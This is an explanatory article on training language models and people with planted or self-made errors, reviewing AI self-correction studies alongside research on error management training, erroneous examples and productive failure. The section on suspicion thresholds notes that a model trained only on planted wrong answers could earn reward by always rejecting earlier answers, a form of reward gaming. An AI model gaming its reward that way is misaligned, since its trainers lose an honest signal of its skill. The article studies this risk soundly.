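# Planting mistakes to train AI models to recover from errors

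## What planted mistakes are and what they are meant to teach

Some trainers deliberately show learners mistakes so that they practise spotting them and recovering from them. Psychologists have studied training built around errors since at least the early 1990s, and AI researchers now try similar methods on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In a simple example from *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions with known answers and wrote a short artificial conversation around each one. The user asks the question, the assistant gives a wrong option, and the user asks the same question again without mentioning the mistake. The model then answers, and it earns a reward only if its answer is right. Without such practice, models tend to repeat whatever answer is already in the conversation.

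The wrong answer in that conversation is a *planted error*, a mistake that the trainer puts in front of the learner. Papers on language models also call it a synthetic or injected error. An *own error* is a mistake the learner makes itself. *Recovery* means reaching a right answer, or a safe state, after a mistake.

The idea of a "safe state" comes from training machines that move, such as cars. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-driving system that engineers trained only on examples of correct driving. On a real road, the car slowly drifted until it straddled the lane boundary, because its training included almost no examples of a car in the wrong place. The engineers then shifted the camera position at random during training and taught the system to steer back. The argument for planting errors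 is that a language model trained only on flawless solutions is in a similar position after its first wrong step.

### What a language model reads before it answers

A language model writes by computing how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is based on the text so far, picking one, adding it to the end and repeating. Everything the model reads before it writes is its *context*, which includes the question, earlier turns of the conversation, any documents and its own reasoning so far. A conversation reaches the model as one long text, with special markers showing where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The model keeps no separate record of which earlier answers it wrote, so a researcher can type a wrong answer between the assistant's markers, and the model will receive it in the same form as a genuine one.

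A *prefill* is planted text at the start of the model's current reasoning or answer, which the model must continue as if it had written it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, used prefills to test whether the location of an error affects whether a model corrects it. In the simplest example, the model corrected the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 when it appeared in the user's message, but ended its turn without correcting it when the same claim began the model's own answer. Tsui ran matched pairs of this kind on 14 open models that had no special training in long reasoning. On average, they lost 64.5% of their accuracy when the error moved from the user's message to their own answer. Tsui worked mainly with open models because most commercial ones do not allow prefills.

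In the 1 + 1 case, the model plainly had the knowledge it needed. So a model can fail to correct an error either because it lacks the knowledge or because it doesn't use it, and training might help with one problem but not the other.

### Noticing, repairing and leaving alone

It is better to think of recovery as three separate skills: noticing an error, repairing it, and leaving correct work alone.

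Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three older models their own wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. In one test, the model had to judge whether the solution was correct; in another, it had to check the solution and fix it. GPT-3.5 judged 82% of its wrong solutions to be wrong but fixed only 27%. Claude 3 Haiku judged only 10% to be wrong but fixed 29%, probably because working through a problem again sometimes gives the right answer, whether or not the model has seen a fault in the first attempt. In the planted conversation above, the reward is for a right answer, so a model can likewise earn it by ignoring the earlier turns and solving the question again. This kind of recovery is useful, but it does not show that the model noticed the mistake.

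Models also often notice a mistake without correcting it. Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5, to announce and correct mistakes in long multiplication. They then gave it errors that a sister model, trained only on clean solutions, had made naturally. It announced a mistake in 78% of cases and corrected 40%. In a quarter of the cases where it failed to correct the error, it wrote the same wrong step again.

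In such cases the model may lack a fact. Practice at self-criticism can't supply a molecular formula that the model never learned. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) connected language models to a program that checked the models' claims against scientific databases. When the program flagged a wrong value and supplied the correct one, the models repaired the error 80% to 97% of the time.

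Leaving correct work alone gets the least attention, since a learner who does it well appears to do nothing. Failing at it is called *overcorrection*, which means rejecting or changing something that was correct. Ordinary accuracy figures hide overcorrection because they show only the net change. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) counted corrected and spoiled answers separately. Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again with a worked solution from another model, Mistral, in its context. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers and spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from about 84% to 67%. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 answers and spoiled 10. The two models gave help of very different quality, but the counts also reflect how many right answers each model started with.

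Overcorrection does more harm the better a learner already is. If a model gets 95 answers in 100 right, a second look that repairs all five wrong answers still does net harm if it spoils six of the others. *MatSciBench* (2025), which tests models on materials science questions, compares five models' answers before and after they reviewed their own work. The review made 342 answers worse and 233 better. In about 70% of the cases where a right answer turned wrong, the model had found a problem that did not exist.

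### Who makes the mistake

A trainer who plants a mistake knows where it is and what the correct version is, which makes grading easy. The trainer can also decide how often mistakes occur and how hard they are to see. But planted mistakes may look nothing like the ones the model later makes itself.

A model's own errors come from gaps in what it has learned, and those same gaps can keep it from noticing them. Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and showed them to the models again as if a user had written them. The models caught only about 4% to 11%. These cases were hard because they were selected from errors the models had already missed, but they are also the cases where help is most needed. Nam and colleagues also distinguish planted errors from a model's own when they discuss the limits of their method. A model facing a planted error has to perform as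 well as it would have without the misleading text. When the error is its own, the model is also inclined towards the wrong answer and may never have been able to solve the problem. Their training brought only limited gains when the models had to improve on their own earlier attempts.

The same distinction applies to training people. Planted mistakes include staged errors, such as a false reading that an instructor sets up on a simulator, and wrong worked examples, in which students study a solution containing someone else's mistake. *A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) pooled 42 papers that compared such examples with correct ones or with ordinary problem-solving.

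In free exploration, by contrast, the trainer arranges for mistakes to happen but does not choose them. *Effectiveness of Error Management Training*, Keith and Frese's 2008 review of 24 studies, describes a software course that works this way. Trainees get basic information about the program and then difficult tasks, with no instructions for solving them. They almost inevitably make mistakes, and the trainer tells them to expect this: "The more errors you make, the more you learn!" The usual comparison group follows step-by-step instructions designed to prevent errors. Similarly, *Error Management Training and Adaptive Expertise in Learning Computed Tomography Interpretation*, a 2024 randomized trial, guided emergency medicine residents towards making their own errors as they learned to read head scans. They later did better on new cases.

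Planted mistakes are meant to teach a trainee, human or machine, to recover from mistakes that the trainer did not plant. Better performance on tasks outside the training is called *transfer*, and Keith and Frese distinguish two forms of it. In *analogical transfer*, the new task resembles the practised ones, so the learned procedure still works. In *adaptive transfer*, the new task has a different structure, and the learner has to change the procedure or invent one.

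### What the three kinds of model training reward

The training method partly determines whether a language model practises on planted errors or its own errors. The three relevant methods differ in what the model gets credit for.

*Supervised fine-tuning* is further training in which a model learns to reproduce example texts. Training makes each next word of the example more likely, and the model does not have to solve anything itself. To teach recovery, the trainer therefore writes the recovery into the example. Wu and colleagues took correct multiplications, worked out line by line, and replaced a correct line with three lines: a wrong result, the announcement "Ah! I made a mistake", and the correct line again. In their illustration, the sum of 9,872 and 86,380 first comes out as 106,252 and, after the announcement, as 96,252. The wrong line stayed in the context, but the researchers "masked"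 it, meaning they left it out of the score, because otherwise the model would also have learned to produce wrong sums.

*Preference training* uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. The common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one while keeping the model close to its starting point. If the prompt contains a planted error, a trainer can mark a correct answer as better and one that goes along with the error as worse. Somebody still has to supply or select both answers.

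In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model writes its own answers, and a checker, often a simple program, compares the final result with the known solution. A right result typically earns one point and a wrong result none. Training then makes the kinds of text that earned points more likely. No example shows the model how to recover from a mistake. If the model makes a false start, abandons it and reaches the right result, training reinforces the whole sequence, but it also reinforces correct answers that had no false start.

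When the trainer plants no mistakes, reinforcement learning is the machine counterpart of free exploration, because the model makes its own mistakes along the way. Wu and colleagues cite 2024 work in which Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning specifically to train models to correct their own errors. Nam and colleagues' experiment is a hybrid in which the trainer plants the earlier mistake and the model produces the answer that earns the reward.

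*Reflective Recovery* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses mistakes that the model originally made itself, but the trainer puts them back in place like a prefill. The researchers let a model try hard mathematics problems, collected the failed attempts and cut each one short, usually halfway. The model then continued from each cut several times. They used supervised fine-tuning to train the model on the continuations that reached the right answer, with the failed beginning as fixed text. Nobody checks whether the mistake came before the cut, so some of the "recoveries" may just continue a beginning that had no mistake in it.

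### Catching more errors by suspecting everything

Suppose a teacher gives a student 100 solutions, 20 of which are wrong. Before training, the student finds 10 of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 4 of the 80 correct ones. After training, the student finds 18 of the wrong ones. The student could find all 20 without learning any mathematics by rejecting all 100 solutions, so we also need to know how many correct solutions the student now rejects. If the number is still 4, the student has become better at telling correct work from incorrect work, which is called *discrimination*. If it has risen to 40, the student may have found more errors because of a lower *suspicion threshold*, meaning that the student needs less evidence of an error before rejecting a solution.

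Polat and colleagues found an almost pure case of this. Their database check caught only 19% of the models' errors about formation energy, the energy that a compound gains or loses when it forms from its elements. So they added a second check, which flagged values when a model gave differing answers to the same question asked several times. Detection rose to 94–95% where the program could read the values, but accuracy did not improve. For Claude Sonnet 5, the second check flagged 94% of all values, including 94% of the correct ones. It also didn't supply the right value, so fewer than half of the flagged answers were correct after the model rewrote them.

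Training on planted errors could push a model the same way. If every earlier answer in the training conversations is wrong, the rule "never accept the earlier answer" works, and nothing in the reward discourages it. On a question with four options, the rule even helps a model that is guessing, because it leaves three options to choose from. The obvious safeguard is to mix in correct material so that needless rejection is penalized. Wu and colleagues did so: 80% of their training solutions contained no error. But when they scored the trained models, they did not count a needless correction as a failure if the next line was right. Li's detection test contained no correct solutions, so GPT-3.5's 82% could reflect skill at detecting errors or a habit of calling solutions wrong.

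## Workplace training that lets people make errors

Psychologists call courses like the software example above *error management training*. Trainees get hard tasks, little instruction and open encouragement to make errors. Michael Frese and the other psychologists who developed this training thought errors were useful as feedback. Keith and Frese give the example of someone who uses a photocopier and has a rough mental picture of how the paper travels through it. An error shows the person which part of that picture is wrong. Earlier learning theorists had advised trainers to prevent errors. B. F. Skinner regarded errors as a form of punishment, which suppresses behaviour for a while without teaching the learner what to do instead. Albert Bandura wanted trainers to guide people to flawless performance and spare them the wasted effort.

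### Hard tasks and encouragement

Heimbeck, Frese and colleagues describe an early course on WordStar, a 1980s word processor, in *Integrating Errors into the Training Process*. In the fifth and sixth hours, the trainers set tasks that nobody had managed in a trial run, such as typing the name of the Danish currency "Øre". Trainees knew that a solution existed, but none of them found it. To limit the frustration, the trainers kept repeating statements such as "I have made an error. Great!" and assured trainees that they could always find a way out. They also repeated "Look at the screen", because the researchers had noticed in pilot studies that people who made an error tended not to look, and so missed information that might have helped them.

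In 2003, Heimbeck and colleagues tested whether such statements have an effect of their own. Eighty-seven university students, in three groups of 29, spent 45 minutes learning the spreadsheet program Excel. The step-by-step group followed written instructions that solved every task, and if a student pressed a wrong key, the experimenter corrected it at once without explanation. The exploring group got the same tasks without the instructions. The encouraged group also worked without instructions, but the experimenter told these students to make errors and learn from them, and put the encouraging statements on a poster beside the screen.

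Right after the course, the encouraged students completed an average of 8.7 steps on tasks of medium difficulty, compared with 6.5 in the exploring group and 5.6 in the step-by-step group. The encouraged students also did better on harder tasks a week later. The exploring group did not do significantly better than the step-by-step group on any of these measures, so the chance to make errors seems to have helped little on its own. On easy tasks, all three groups did about equally well.

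*Examining the Impact of Error Encouragement on Training Outcomes* (Lyons, 2014) summarizes an older experiment with a contrary result. Ivancic taught 40 people to use e-mail software, and error encouragement improved neither the speed nor the quality of their later work.

### The pooled results

In their 2008 review, Keith and Frese counted a course as error management training only if trainees explored on their own and the trainer explicitly encouraged errors. They found 24 such studies, with 2,183 participants. Every study compared the method with other training rather than no training, and all but one assigned participants at random.

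They reported the results as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. If two groups average 60 and 50 points and the standard deviation is 20 points, d is 0.5. Overall, d was 0.44 in favour of error management training. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee from an error management course did better than about 67% of the people in the comparison courses. That figure would be 79% with a d of 0.80, and 50% with no difference between the groups.

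| Which results | Studies | People | Average d |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 24 | 2,183 | 0.44 |
| Performance during training | 4 | 505 | −0.15 |
| Performance after training | 20 | 1,678 | 0.56 |
| Tasks similar to those practised (analogical transfer) | 13 | 1,647 | 0.20 |
| Tasks with a new structure (adaptive transfer) | 11 | 536 | 0.80 |
| Tasks with clear feedback | 17 | 1,178 | 0.56 |
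| Tasks with unclear feedback | 7 | 1,005 | 0.19 |
| Compared with step-by-step training | 16 | 1,257 | 0.58 |
| Compared with exploration without encouragement | 13 | 1,158 | 0.19 |

Five studies used both kinds of comparison course and so count in both of the last two rows.

The effect of error management training depended most on whether performance was measured during training or after it, and almost as much on the type of task. Psychologists call such features *moderators*. The training helped most when people later faced problems that the course had not taught them to solve. For a job that consists of one fixed procedure, Keith and Frese think teaching the procedure directly may work as well and take less time.

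They also concluded that exploration and encouragement both contribute. Error management training had a larger advantage over step-by-step courses, which usually offer neither, than over exploration alone. But the advantage over exploration alone is small and statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for a benefit and ignores possible harm. Neither this advantage nor the 0.20 for familiar tasks would be significant on the more usual two-sided test.

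The larger figures need some caution too. When a study tested people on tasks of different difficulty, Keith and Frese used only the hardest, because their theory predicts the benefit there. The overall 0.44 therefore describes hard tasks better than ordinary ones. The studies of new tasks were also small, averaging about 49 people, compared with 127 for familiar tasks. Small studies tend to exaggerate effects if researchers publish mainly their successes. That is less of a worry here because 11 of the 24 studies were unpublished.

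"Workplace training" is also a loose description of these studies. Only six recruited employees, and the rest used students. Twenty-one taught software or database searching, and the other three used decision-making tasks on a computer. None of the studies measured how well people did their jobs afterwards.

### Worse during the course, better afterwards

Trainees who are busy making errors can be expected to get less done, but the pooled d of −0.15 for performance during training is too close to zero, and comes from too few studies, to prove this. The difference is clearer in one experiment from Keith's dissertation, *Self-regulatory processes in error management training*, in which 110 students learned a computer program either with error management or with instructions designed to prevent errors. The error management group did worse during the course but better on new tasks afterwards.

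Psychologists have found the same reversal in other kinds of practice. In 1979 Shea and Morgan taught people three movements, either one at a time or in random order. Those who learned one movement at a time did better during practice but worse on a later test. An employer who judges courses by how smoothly trainees work during them could easily choose the less effective one.

### Where error training did badly

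Two of the 24 studies found error management training clearly worse than the alternative. In 2001 Debowski, Wood and Bandura taught 48 people to search an electronic database. Trainees whom a trainer guided and corrected did better than those who explored (d = 0.73). The guided trainees also ended the course more confident and satisfied.

One likely reason is that the explorers often could not tell when they had made an error. Someone who inserts a table into a document can see whether it worked, but a beginner who searches a database may not know whether the records it returns are the right ones. (In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the checker solves this problem.) In the pooled results, only the tasks with clear feedback showed a significant benefit, which is consistent with this explanation, but the difference between clear and unclear feedback just missed significance.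 The people classifying the studies also agreed less about feedback than about any other feature.

Another experiment in the review, by Wood and colleagues, did find a benefit from error management training on a database-searching task, with a d of 0.69. Its comparison group explored without encouragement, whereas Debowski's had a trainer to correct them. The two results are consistent if a knowledgeable trainer helps most when people cannot see their own errors.

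In 2002 Gully and colleagues gave 181 people a simulated radar task, in which they tracked targets and made decisions about them. Nobody got step-by-step instructions. The researchers encouraged errors in one group, told another to avoid them and told the rest to do their best. The group told to avoid errors beat the group encouraged to make them by about half a standard deviation. However, the researchers measured performance on the last training trial, when error-based training may still be at a disadvantage. Lyons adds that such tasks leave people little time to stop and think about an error.

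The effect also depended on the person. In Gully's experiment, encouragement helped people with high cognitive ability and people who were open to new experiences. In Keith's experiment with 110 students, ability predicted performance during training under both methods, but it predicted later performance on new tasks only among students who had followed instructions. Less able students may therefore struggle while they practise with errors and catch up by the test. If so, Gully's team measured too early to see them catch up, although the two experiments used very different tasks.

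Heimbeck and colleagues expected students who enjoy learning new skills to gain the most from errors, but found no sign of this. Students with a strong wish to prove their ability to others did relatively better with step-by-step instructions.

### Why it might work

In *Self-Regulation in Error Management Training* (2005), Keith and Frese tested an explanation of how this training works. They argued that errors give people practice in *emotion control* (managing frustration and worry) and *metacognition* (planning, monitoring and evaluating their own work). Both should help people handle new problems without assistance.

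The participants were 55 education students who had never used PowerPoint. Everyone read the same two-page manual and then had 30 minutes to copy printed slides as closely as possible. Eighteen students followed step-by-step instructions. Seventeen got the usual encouragement but no instructions. Another 20 got the encouragement and, from the second slide on, a list of questions to ask themselves, such as "What is my problem? What am I trying to achieve?"

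The students thought aloud during training, and the researchers sorted their remarks. "I click on textbox" counted as a plain description of the task, while "That's because I have clicked on this pen here" counted as metacognition. The researchers measured emotion control by asking the students afterwards how they had reacted to difficulties, for instance whether they had calmly considered how to continue.

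For the test, everyone copied three harder slides without instructions or a manual. The groups did almost equally well on the parts that needed functions they had already used, with about 25 correct subtasks each. On the parts that needed new functions, such as making a bar chart, the step-by-step group completed 9.5 subtasks on average, the encouraged group 10.5, and the group with encouragement and questions 12.4. By chance, the step-by-step students had started with more relevant computer knowledge. After the researchers adjusted for computer experience, error management training had an advantage of d = 0.75. Without the adjustment, the advantage was not statistically significant.

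A *mediator* is an intermediate step through which a cause has its effect. If emotion control and metacognition are the mediators, error management training should increase both, and students who have more of them should do better on new tasks. Among students with equal levels of both, the type of training should make no difference. The data fitted all three predictions. For example, metacognitive remarks made up about 1% of what students said in the step-by-step group, 5% in the encouraged group and 7% in the group with the questions.

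The evidence on emotion control is weaker than the evidence on metacognition, because the students rated themselves after the test. Those who had just done badly may have remembered being less calm than they were. The metacognitive remarks were recorded during training, so they don't have this problem. The list of questions was a more direct test of metacognition, but its result was inconclusive. The questions led to more metacognitive remarks, but the gain in test scores over encouragement alone could easily have been chance in groups this small. *Making Errors and Visualizing Success* (Brucher, 2020) tested a different addition, symbolic rehearsal, with some of the trainees in a software course and found that it made no significant difference.

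Another, simpler explanation is that everybody had to work without instructions in the test, which the other groups had done for the whole course and the step-by-step group had hardly done before.

### Experiments since 2008

Several later experiments found the same benefit, but others did not. The residents who learned to read head scans by making errors did better on new cases, and *Team Error Management Training* (Gray, 2019) found that the method helped teams of three adapt more efficiently. There is less support for the explanation of why the method works.

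In 2010 Carter and Beier taught working-age adults to use the database program Microsoft Access. Immediately after the course, error management training gave the best results on new tasks. A week later, people who had received both step-by-step instructions and the encouraging statements did just as well, although the instructions had given them little chance to make errors. Neither emotion control nor metacognition explained the differences. Lyons thinks this experiment suggests that a relaxed attitude to errors may matter as much as the errors themselves.

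Lyons also objects to the usual comparison with step-by-step instructions, which prevent errors but also remove the need to plan, explore and check. If the step-by-step group does worse, the reason could be the lack of errors or the lack of independence. Lyons therefore separated two messages that trainers normally give together, "make errors" and "learn from your errors". A modified course told trainees to do their best to avoid errors but to learn from any they made.

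In Lyons's first experiment, people learned to make decisions about repairing an astronaut's damaged spacesuit. The standard and modified courses both led to better results on new problems than error-avoidant training. The two courses did not differ significantly, so people did not need to be pushed to make errors on this task. The second experiment taught a fine motor skill. The standard course produced no better results than error-avoidant training, and the modified course produced worse results than both. Emotion control and metacognition did not explain the results of either experiment.

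Loh and colleagues (2013), whose work Lyons also summarizes, studied 164 people learning a decision-making task. Some were encouraged to make errors, some were advised to avoid them, and some were given no advice. The encouraged group made more errors but worked more efficiently than the group advised to avoid them. It was no more efficient than the group given no advice, which suggests that advising people to avoid errors made them less efficient, while encouraging errors had little effect.

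Schmidt, Schauwinhold and colleagues (2024), in *Safety management within the scope of teaching practical clinical skills*, tested how messages about errors affect resuscitation training. They recruited 430 first-year students of medicine and other health professions. Everyone watched the same demonstration and practised on a manikin with feedback from a tutor. Before practising, one group heard in a video that errors are an important part of learning, another heard that they should avoid errors, and a control group saw no video.

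A week later, 64% of the encouraged students pressed the chest to the correct depth, compared with about 40% in each of the other groups. Before the training, the figures were 46% for the encouraged group, 35% for the control group and 27% for the error-avoiding group, so most of the encouraged group's lead over the error-avoiding group already existed. All three groups did about equally well on compression speed. The researchers mainly concluded that encouragement did no harm, which their data support.

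### Mistakes that the trainer chooses

Keith and Frese excluded the three studies closest to planting errors from their review, because the researchers had selected the errors for the trainees or had not given the usual encouragement.

Lorenzet, Salas and Tannenbaum (2005), in *Benefiting From Mistakes*, taught presentation software to 90 undergraduates who had never used it. Before the course, an expert listed the errors that beginners commonly make with the program. One group's training led them into these errors and then helped them recover from each one. The other students got training designed to prevent errors. Afterwards, the guided-error students worked faster and more accurately, and had more *self-efficacy*, or confidence in their ability to do the task.

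In free exploration, a trainee may never run into an important error, or may make one without noticing. Guided errors avoid both risks. The expert picked errors that beginners make, so the planted errors probably resembled the students' own. Among the human studies, this one is most like the examples that Wu and colleagues wrote for a language model, in which a wrong line is followed by its correction. But the guided-error students got both the errors and instruction in how to fix them, and the comparison group got neither, so the experiment can't separate the value of meeting a mistake from the value of learning how to undo it.

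Guided learning from people's own errors has also worked for a physical skill. *The Influence of Guided Error-Based Learning on Motor Skills Self-Efficacy and Achievement* (2018) describes a six-week course on the ball game pétanque. The 37 students whose lessons were based on errors that students made ended with better skills and higher self-efficacy than the 38 whose lessons stressed correct movements.

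Ivancic and Hesketh (2000), in *Learning from errors in a driving simulation*, studied how people learn from making errors and from watching them. In one experiment, 22 people drove a simulated route designed to provoke errors, and 22 drove a straight road without obstacles. Those on the difficult route later drove better in similar situations and coped better with a new one. They were also less confident in their driving afterwards. Some of the benefit may have come from practising harder driving rather than from making errors, because the straight road offered so little to practise.

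Keith and Frese report that people who made more errors in training did worse on a later test, which contradicts the slogan that more errors mean more learning. However, they tended not to repeat the particular errors they had made.

In the other experiment, participants watched a video of someone else driving. The driver either handled each situation correctly or made mistakes, such as running a stop light and crashing. There was weak evidence that watching the mistakes helped in similar situations, and no evidence that it helped in a new one.

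Joung, Hesketh and Neal, in *Using 'war stories' to train for adaptive performance*, also taught with other people's mistakes, as teachers do with wrong worked examples, but had more success. Their 59 participants were experienced firefighters training to command at incidents. One group studied stories, based on real events, about commanders who made errors, such as underestimating the resources needed, and the other studied stories of successful command. In new scenarios, the firefighters who had studied errors identified more problems. Their experience may have helped, since they knew enough to work out why a decision was wrong. However, a count of problems doesn't show whether they also objected to sound decisions. The same question comes up when trainers make automated equipment fail on purpose.

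## Wrong examples and failed attempts in the classroom

Teachers use mistakes in two main ways. They give pupils a written solution with a planted error to find and explain, or they have pupils try to solve a problem before being taught how, and so make their own errors. Both methods have produced gains in experiments, but errors can also do harm. Students sometimes remember a wrong test answer as a fact, and people with impaired memory often learn better if they make no errors.

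### Finding an error in someone else's work

Many children think that 0.25 is larger than 0.7 because 25 is larger than 7. A teacher can show them this mistake in the work of an invented classmate and ask what the classmate did wrong. A pupil who makes the same mistake may then see why it is wrong.

Durkin (2009), in *The Effectiveness Of Comparing Correct and Incorrect Examples*, studied 74 fourth- and fifth-grade pupils learning about the size of decimals. One group, chosen at random, compared incorrect examples with correct ones, while the other compared pairs of correct examples. The pupils who saw errors learned the correct procedures better and remembered more of the key concepts. Durkin and Bethany Rittle-Johnson, who published the experiment in 2012, found that the benefit did not depend on the pupils' prior knowledge.

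Wrong examples can also work better than ordinary practice. In *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system* (Adams, McLaren and colleagues, 2014), 208 middle school students worked on decimals at a computer. Some identified, explained and corrected a fictional student's errors, while the rest solved equivalent problems with feedback. The two groups did about equally well right after the lesson, but those who had corrected errors did better on a later test. The Learning Scientists, in *Learning Math from Errors*, note that this held for students of varying ability, although those who worked on errors liked the lesson less.

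The same students also judged their own test performance more accurately. This is some evidence that they had not simply become more suspicious, since doubting every answer improves a person's judgements only if most of the answers are wrong.

Wrong examples work less well for beginners who have to find the errors themselves. In 2007, Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl taught probability to six groups of students. Some groups saw only correct solutions, some a mixture of correct and incorrect ones, and some the same mixture with the errors highlighted. Half the groups also had to write explanations. On problems unlike those in the lesson, students who already knew a fair amount did better after the mixture, but students who knew little did better after only correct solutions. Highlighting the errors helped the weaker students, while the stronger ones could find them anyway.

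Große and Renkl found the same pattern in a second experiment, which also suggested a reason for it. Students who saw incorrect solutions talked less about the principles behind the calculation, the kind of explanation that helps most. A beginner who is looking for a mistake may have little attention left for the method. Durkin's pupils were also beginners, but they were given a correct example to compare with each error, which probably explains why even the weaker pupils benefited.

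On average, studying wrong examples has a small benefit. In *A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research*, Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss combined 177 results and found an advantage of g = 0.136 for wrong examples. (Hedges' g is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples.) The average pupil who studied wrong examples therefore did better than about 55% of the pupils in the comparison groups. Some experiments found no benefit. In *Supplementing problem solving with erroneous examples does not improve learning*, undergraduates practised fractions with a computer tutor, and adding wrong examples to the problems made no significant difference.

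*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) pooled 55 studies of worked examples of every kind and found an average benefit of g = 0.48. The benefit was larger in studies that used only correct examples than in studies that used incorrect ones, whether alone or mixed with correct ones. The studies may also have differed in their pupils and topics, but a teacher with time for only one kind of example should probably choose correct ones.

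### Trying a problem before the lesson

The learning scientist Manu Kapur developed a teaching method called *productive failure*. In one of his tasks, pupils who have never heard of standard deviation see how many goals several footballers scored each year and have to work out which player is the most consistent. A pupil might calculate how far each year's total is above or below the player's average and then add up the differences. But the good years cancel out the bad ones, so the sum is zero for every player. Afterwards, the teacher discusses attempts like this one and shows how squaring the differences solves the problem.

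The teacher chooses a problem that the pupils will probably fail to solve but doesn't choose their mistakes, so the errors reflect the ideas each pupil brings to the problem. The method resembles error management training in this respect, but here a teacher explains the correct solution at the end.

In 2021, Tanmay Sinha and Kapur pooled 53 studies, with 166 comparisons between pupils who tried problems first and pupils who had the lesson first. Those who tried problems first scored higher on tests of understanding and transfer (g = 0.36, 95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). The average pupil in that group did better than about 64% of those who had the lesson first. On tests that only required pupils to carry out a procedure, the order made no difference (g = −0.03).

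The lessons that followed Kapur's design most closely had larger effects. It helped if pupils worked in groups and came up with several solutions, and if the teacher then built the lesson on those solutions. In more than half of the comparisons, the teacher did not build on the pupils' solutions. A lesson that only explains the standard method may leave pupils unsure what was wrong with their own.

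Children in second to fifth grade did slightly better when the lesson came before the problem. In most of these studies, the children had made several attempts, so they had not just given up. Sinha and Kapur suggest that what the children already knew may have had too little to do with the topic. Teaching the lesson first also worked slightly better for general skills, such as designing a fair experiment. A pupil who designs a bad experiment may get no sign that it is bad, which was also the problem for beginners searching a database.

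There are reasons to be careful with the average. Kapur developed the method being assessed, and the search covered only papers that cited Kapur's work. About half the comparisons did not assign pupils at random. Their effects were somewhat larger than those in the randomized comparisons, although the difference could be due to chance. Sinha and Kapur also estimated the effect after allowing for unpublished studies and got 0.87. Such corrections usually make an effect smaller, but this one uses only the statistically significant results, which can inflate the estimate when the true effect varies between studies, so 0.36 is the safer figure.

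Critics also object to some of the comparison lessons. In a 2014 experiment by Kapur, one group learned the standard method and then had to spend a long time solving a single problem in several ways. This gave both groups the same task. But few teachers would plan such a lesson, and pupils who already know a working method have little reason to look for others.

Researchers who favour teaching first usually start from *cognitive load theory*, which holds that people can keep only a few things in mind at once, and that beginners who search for a solution use up the capacity they need for learning. *Exploring factors influencing the effectiveness of explicit instruction* (Chen and Kalyuga, 2019) suggests that whether teaching should come before problem solving may depend partly on *element interactivity*, the number of parts of a problem that a learner has to consider together. If a problem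 has many connected parts, a beginner's failed attempt may produce little that a teacher can build on.

### Errors that people are sure about

After feedback, people are more likely to correct an error they were confident about than one they were unsure about. Psychologists call this the *hypercorrection effect*. Suppose two people think Minnesota is the largest US state east of the Mississippi, but one is certain and the other is guessing. When both learn that the answer is Georgia, the person who was certain is more likely to remember it.

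In *Memory and truth*, Metcalfe and Eich (2019) asked whether confident people learn any surprising answer in this way, even a false one. In their first experiment, 29 students answered 64 general knowledge questions and rated their confidence in each answer. After each answer, a red word appeared for two seconds, and the students had to memorize it. The word was the correct answer if the student had been wrong, and a plausible wrong answer if the student had been right. The students did not know which red words were correct.

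In later experiments, the researchers also showed false answers to students who were already wrong. They measured the link between a student's original confidence and later memory for the red word on a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means no link. Across the last three experiments, the link averaged 0.32 when a true answer followed an error and 0.21 when a false answer followed an error. It averaged −0.06, practically zero, when a false answer followed a correct one.

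So people who knew the right answer did not show the effect, even when they were no more confident than those who were wrong. They could often tell that the red word was wrong, because someone who knows where the Mississippi runs will not accept Texas. People who were confidently wrong lacked that knowledge, and their confidence went with better memory for both true and false corrections.

Hypercorrection suggests that pupils learn most from working on misconceptions they firmly believe, such as the rule that a decimal with more digits is larger, and less from careless slips. But these experiments compare errors only with other errors, so they don't show that making a confident error is better than never making it. People also tend to be confident about subjects they know well, and when they hear the correct answer, they often say they knew it all along. A confident error may therefore be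 easy to correct partly because the person already knows most of what is needed.

The effect also depends on people committing to their own answer. A planted error in a classmate's work may have less of this effect on a pupil who would never have made that error. Productive failure has an advantage here because pupils must propose their own ideas before learning what is wrong with them.

### Wrong answers that students remember as facts

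Every multiple-choice question shows the student several false answers. Roediger and Marsh (2005), in *The positive and negative consequences of multiple-choice testing*, gave students a multiple-choice test and later asked them general knowledge questions without any options, warning them not to guess. Taking the first test helped them recall the right answers. But the more wrong options they had read, the smaller this benefit was, and the more often they answered with one of those options. In *Memorial consequences of multiple-choice testing on immediate and delayed tests*, the benefit and the harm were both smaller after a week but still present.

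Marsh, Roediger and colleagues (2007) concluded in *The memorial consequences of multiple-choice testing* that the benefit of such tests is usually larger than the harm. It depends on the student, however. In *Memorial Consequences of Answering SAT II Questions*, Marsh, Agarwal and Roediger used old questions from American college admission tests. Students who did well on the multiple-choice questions gained from answering them. Weaker undergraduates gained less, and weaker high school students ended up worse off. The harm comes mostly from wrong options that students choose and then believe, and weaker students choose more of them.

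True/false tests carry the same risk. James and Storm (2025), in *Sorry, Am I Intruding?*, had 128 undergraduates read passages about Joan of Arc and Machu Picchu and judge statements about them, either before or after reading. Half the statements were false, for example that Joan took a vow of silence (it was a vow of chastity). Five minutes after the last task, the students answered questions about the passages in their own words. They gave the false answer 19% of the time if they had judged the false statement after reading, 13% if they had judged it before reading, and 3% if the fact had not been in the test.

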